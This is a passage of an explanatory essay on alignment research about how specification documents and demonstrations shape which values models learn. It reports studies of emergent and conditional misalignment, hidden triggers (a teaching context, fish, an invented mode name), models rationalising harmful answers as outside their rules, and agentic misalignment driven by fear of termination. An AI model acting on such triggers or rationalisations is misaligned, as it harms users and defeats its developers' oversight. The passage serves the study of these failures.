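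where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in modern slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro thought that the specification allowed the model to push back. Claude Sonnet 4 thought that it entitled the user to have the family's own text rewritten.

Zhang and colleagues caution that the values came from Claude's conversations, that Claude models did much of the scoring, and that differences in training can also make models disagree. They tested OpenAI's specification, not Claude's constitution, so their rates don't apply to the difficult advice data.

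If two principles imply opposite labels for the same case, more examples can't locate the boundary, because the developer has not yet decided on one. The difficult advice process could produce such contradictions without anyone noticing, because step 6 shows Claude only the relevant section of the constitution. If two sections conflict, Claude could give opposite advice on two similar dilemmas by following the section it was shown for each.

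## Identical demonstrations that teach different values

Even when a developer's written principles don't conflict, her demonstrations can fit more than one of them. Something other than the demonstrations then determines which principle the model learns. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an experiment about cheese.

### The cheese experiment

The demonstrations were chat transcripts in which an assistant preferred six cheeses common in America, such as cream cheese, to six European ones, such as Brie. An assistant would make these choices if it valued affordable things, if it valued American things, or if it simply liked those six cheeses.

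Li and colleagues wrote two model specifications that explain the same preferences differently, one by affordability and the other by a preference for America. They generated a varied collection of documents discussing each specification and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each collection. This stage, called *model spec midtraining*, comes after pretraining on vast amounts of ordinary text and before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese transcripts.

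The tests covered topics unrelated to cheese. For affordability, the models chose between items in areas such as art, literature, transportation and fashion. For pro-America values, they gave opinions on economic and cultural politics. Across four training seeds, the first model consistently preferred the more affordable items and the second endorsed more pro-America positions. Control models trained on the documents but not the cheese transcripts showed the same values less strongly.

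The transcripts are an incomplete teaching set, so the result depends on the learner's habits, or in statistical terms its *prior*, which is how plausible it finds each rule before seeing the demonstrations. For two rules $A$ and $B$ and demonstrations $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Affordability and a preference for America predict the cheese transcripts equally well, so the middle fraction is 1 and the odds between the two values stay the same however many transcripts the model sees.

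The transcripts can still strengthen both values by ruling out other rules. Suppose that after reading the documents, a learner assigns a 30 percent probability to affordability, 5 percent to America, 5 percent to a preference for only those six cheeses, and 60 percent to no consistent preference. The transcripts eliminate the last possibility, which raises the probability of affordability to 75 percent. A neural network doesn't carry out this calculation, but a similar effect would explain why documents and transcripts together worked better than documents alone.

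Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and measured this joint effect directly. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the value, the effect is

$$\bigl[T(\text{both}) - T(\text{documents only})\bigr] - \bigl[T(\text{cheese only}) - T(\text{neither})\bigr].$$

Across six models and two values, seven of the twelve effects were above zero, one of them barely, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had a clear effect for America (0.16) but none for affordability (−0.04), while Mistral Nemo had the reverse (0.01 and 0.20). An effect can be positive even when the transcripts move a model away from the value. In OLMo, the cheese transcripts made the model that had read the America documents *less* pro-America, but the effect was still 0.09 because the transcripts lowered the score even more in the model that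 had not read those documents.

Baines and colleagues trained each model only once and lacked some of the original data and scoring code, so their results don't overturn the original finding. But the results do suggest that the effect is small and varies from model to model.

### From cheese to agents

Li and colleagues also tried the method on agentic misalignment tests like the ones Anthropic used for Claude. Their specification explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single-turn conversations without tools.

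| Training | Qwen2.5 32B, misaligned | Qwen3 32B, misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents alone did far worse than the combined training. When Baines and colleagues tested the released models themselves, they measured 3 percent for Qwen2.5 and 11 percent for Qwen3 after the combined training. The Qwen3 result is only about three points better than training on demonstrations with reasoning.

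Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same misalignment rate. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they had it. These figures come from one training seed and don't count the 41 million tokens of documents the models also trained on.

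With the most data, Qwen3 did about as well on demonstrations with reasoning alone, and both versions came close to zero. A prior should matter less as evidence accumulates, but only if the new demonstrations help distinguish between the rules.

Midtraining had less effect in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on stories about AI systems that behave well, and another on stories about systems that behave badly. After reasoning training, the two did about equally well on realistic agent tests. But these documents were fiction rather than explanations of a specification, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so neither copy saw demonstrations of good behavior that the stories could have helped it interpret.

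### Bare rules, detailed rules and explained rules

A specification can be longer because it explains its rules or because it has more of them. Li and colleagues compared three versions with the same five core rules. The first had only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third added many subrules until it was as long as the second. They trained on the same amount of text for each version.

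Both longer versions lowered the misalignment rate. They also made the models less likely to reinterpret their own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

| Specification | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

Because the lengths are equal, this is better evidence for the effect of giving reasons than the Claude experiments, where the improved responses could have differed in several ways at once.

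But in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that reasons made little difference. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three constitutions that also shared five rules. The first gave no reasons. In the second, the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from the interests of the United States. The models learned these reasons well enough to cite them when asked about their choices.

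The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking a rule by answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. All three learned to answer them about equally often. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, they first argued that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade knife is "just a small weapon". After the same rewards, the original model argued this way in 34 percent of its harmful answers. Models that had a reason for the rule were no less likely to argue that it didn't apply.

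The two experiments tested different kinds of reasons. Li and colleagues explained the purpose of each rule, which can help a model apply it to a new case. In the third constitution, the model avoids harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, but that reason doesn't help much in deciding what counts as harm. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model, once per constitution, but their result is still a reason not to assume that any explanation will work.

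### Gemini 3 Flash

In June 2026, Google DeepMind described a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B. The team listed desirable traits, then generated documents about them and single-turn chats that demonstrated them. It then tested the model in unfamiliar situations, including agent tasks that rewarded breaking a constraint and long conversations with a simulated user who had delusions.

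Fine-tuning on the chats improved results on every alignment test. Midtraining improved results on most of them, often adding to the gain from the chats, but it was hard to get working. The team spent weeks without a positive result and often damaged the model's general abilities. Early midtrained models could list the traits but didn't reliably act on them in conversation.

One of the failures with chat data came from showing only one side of a boundary. The team wanted the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they generated examples in which it did. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but they were all consistent with always asking. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped make up for the lack of variety.

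### The same code with a different request

In the cheese experiment, what a model learns from demonstrations depends on what it reads before them. It can also depend on the context within each demonstration. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant writes insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, such as by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

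In a control experiment, the assistant's code was the same, but the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The broad misalignment did not appear. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditional misalignment* that the assistant's behavior in the control doesn't require malicious intent.

The request is part of the example, so changing it changes which rules fit. Flaws the user didn't request fit the rule "harm the user secretly" but not "do what the user asks". When the user does request the flaws, they fit "do what the user asks", which the model already followed, so it doesn't need to learn a new rule.

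Framing can have a similar effect without any training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) kept the harmful text in a prompt the same and varied how the prompt presented it. Presenting it as demonstrations to follow raised broad misalignment by 30 percentage points for financial advice and 32 for sports advice.

But the code still did some harm when the request was educational. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they put the same questions in a message about preparing class materials, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time. The training examples also fit the rule "behave badly when the user mentions teaching", and GPT-4.1 seems to have partly learned it. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

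Harmless examples can also put a boundary in the wrong place. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20 percent that were for fish contained poison, and the rest were safe and had no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to the ordinary test questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. It had learned from the safe recipes to limit the bad behavior to prompts related to fish, but not that the behavior was wrong.

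*Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites an argument that a model learns something as broad as malice from code because the broad solution is more stable than a narrow one and fits the training data with a lower loss. If so, many language models have a prior that favors general bad character over "write insecure code and otherwise behave well". But this prior isn't universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment appeared late in training, and stopping earlier avoided it while keeping an average of 93 percent of the coding skill the training was meant to teach.

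The control doesn't always work either. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both versions of the code. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder toward misaligned answers when the flaws were unrequested. After full training, though, the models trained with educational requests gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for the models trained on unrequested flaws.

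In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents about AI systems that behave unsafely only in a special mode with an invented name. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice written in a distinctive style, such as German, with the mode's name in the prompt. Without the name in the prompt, the model still tended to use the style but gave dangerous advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that wasn't trained on the documents.

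The documents had therefore changed which parts of the same data the model generalized from. But the results did not replicate reliably in a smaller and a larger model, and prompts that resembled the training prompts brought back some of the misbehavior. Simply telling the model in the training prompts to give harmful advice worked at least as well as the documents.

### Demonstrations that separate the values

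Instead of trying to change the model's prior, a developer can add demonstrations that fit only the value she wants. Suppose she wants the cheese model to value affordability:

| Demonstrated choice | Fits "affordable"? | Fits "American"? |
|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese over Brie | yes | yes |
| Cheap imported cheese over expensive American cheese | yes | no |
| Cheap imported bicycle over expensive American bicycle | yes | no |
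| Cheap American bicycle over expensive imported bicycle | yes | yes |

The second choice rules out a general preference for America, but the model could still care about price only when choosing cheese. The third extends the lesson beyond cheese. The fourth rules out the rule "prefer cheap cheese and foreign bicycles".

Baines and colleagues tested this approach with an invented shipping business, in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes AI dispatchers that follow a charter, which gives priority to qualified crews with the fewest voyages that year. Another describes dispatchers that maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. In the ambiguous demonstrations, both motives lead to the same choice. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter when the motives conflicted:

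| Earlier documents (190 million tokens) | All 8,192 demonstrations ambiguous | 164 favor the charter | 164 favor profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 92% | 13% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 77% | 5% |
| About profit | 5% | 38% | 0% |

With unrelated documents, replacing 2 percent of the demonstrations with separating ones raised charter-following from 37 to 77 percent. The charter documents raised it to 90 percent but took 190 million tokens. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the separating demonstrations did better than the documents, reaching 85 percent compared with 75. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model learned almost nothing from the separating demonstrations, so the method's success also depends on the model being trained.

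Only 2 percent of the demonstrations contain evidence about which motive is right. Suppose a charter-follower would make a certain choice 90 percent of the time and a profit-seeker 10 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, one demonstration of that choice multiplies the odds in favor of the charter by nine, so two are enough to turn odds of 9 to 1 against it into 9 to 1 in favor.

A few careless demonstrations can hurt as much as a few good ones help. The charter-trained model fell from 90 to 13 percent when 164 demonstrations favored profit, yet it described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. In the agentic misalignment tests, Baines and colleagues replaced 2 percent of Qwen2.5's good demonstrations with bad ones. Its misalignment rate rose from 6 to 31 percent with midtraining and reached 65 percent without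 it, so the midtraining documents gave some protection.

Demonstrations can separate the intended value only from rivals that the developer has thought of, and she can't demonstrate every rule. Baines and colleagues tested whether documents could fill the gaps. The charter has seven rules for choosing a crew, but only five determined the choice in any demonstration in this experiment. Models learned those five almost perfectly with or without the charter documents. For the other two, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 percent and the larger Gemma's from 26 to 37 percent. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions.
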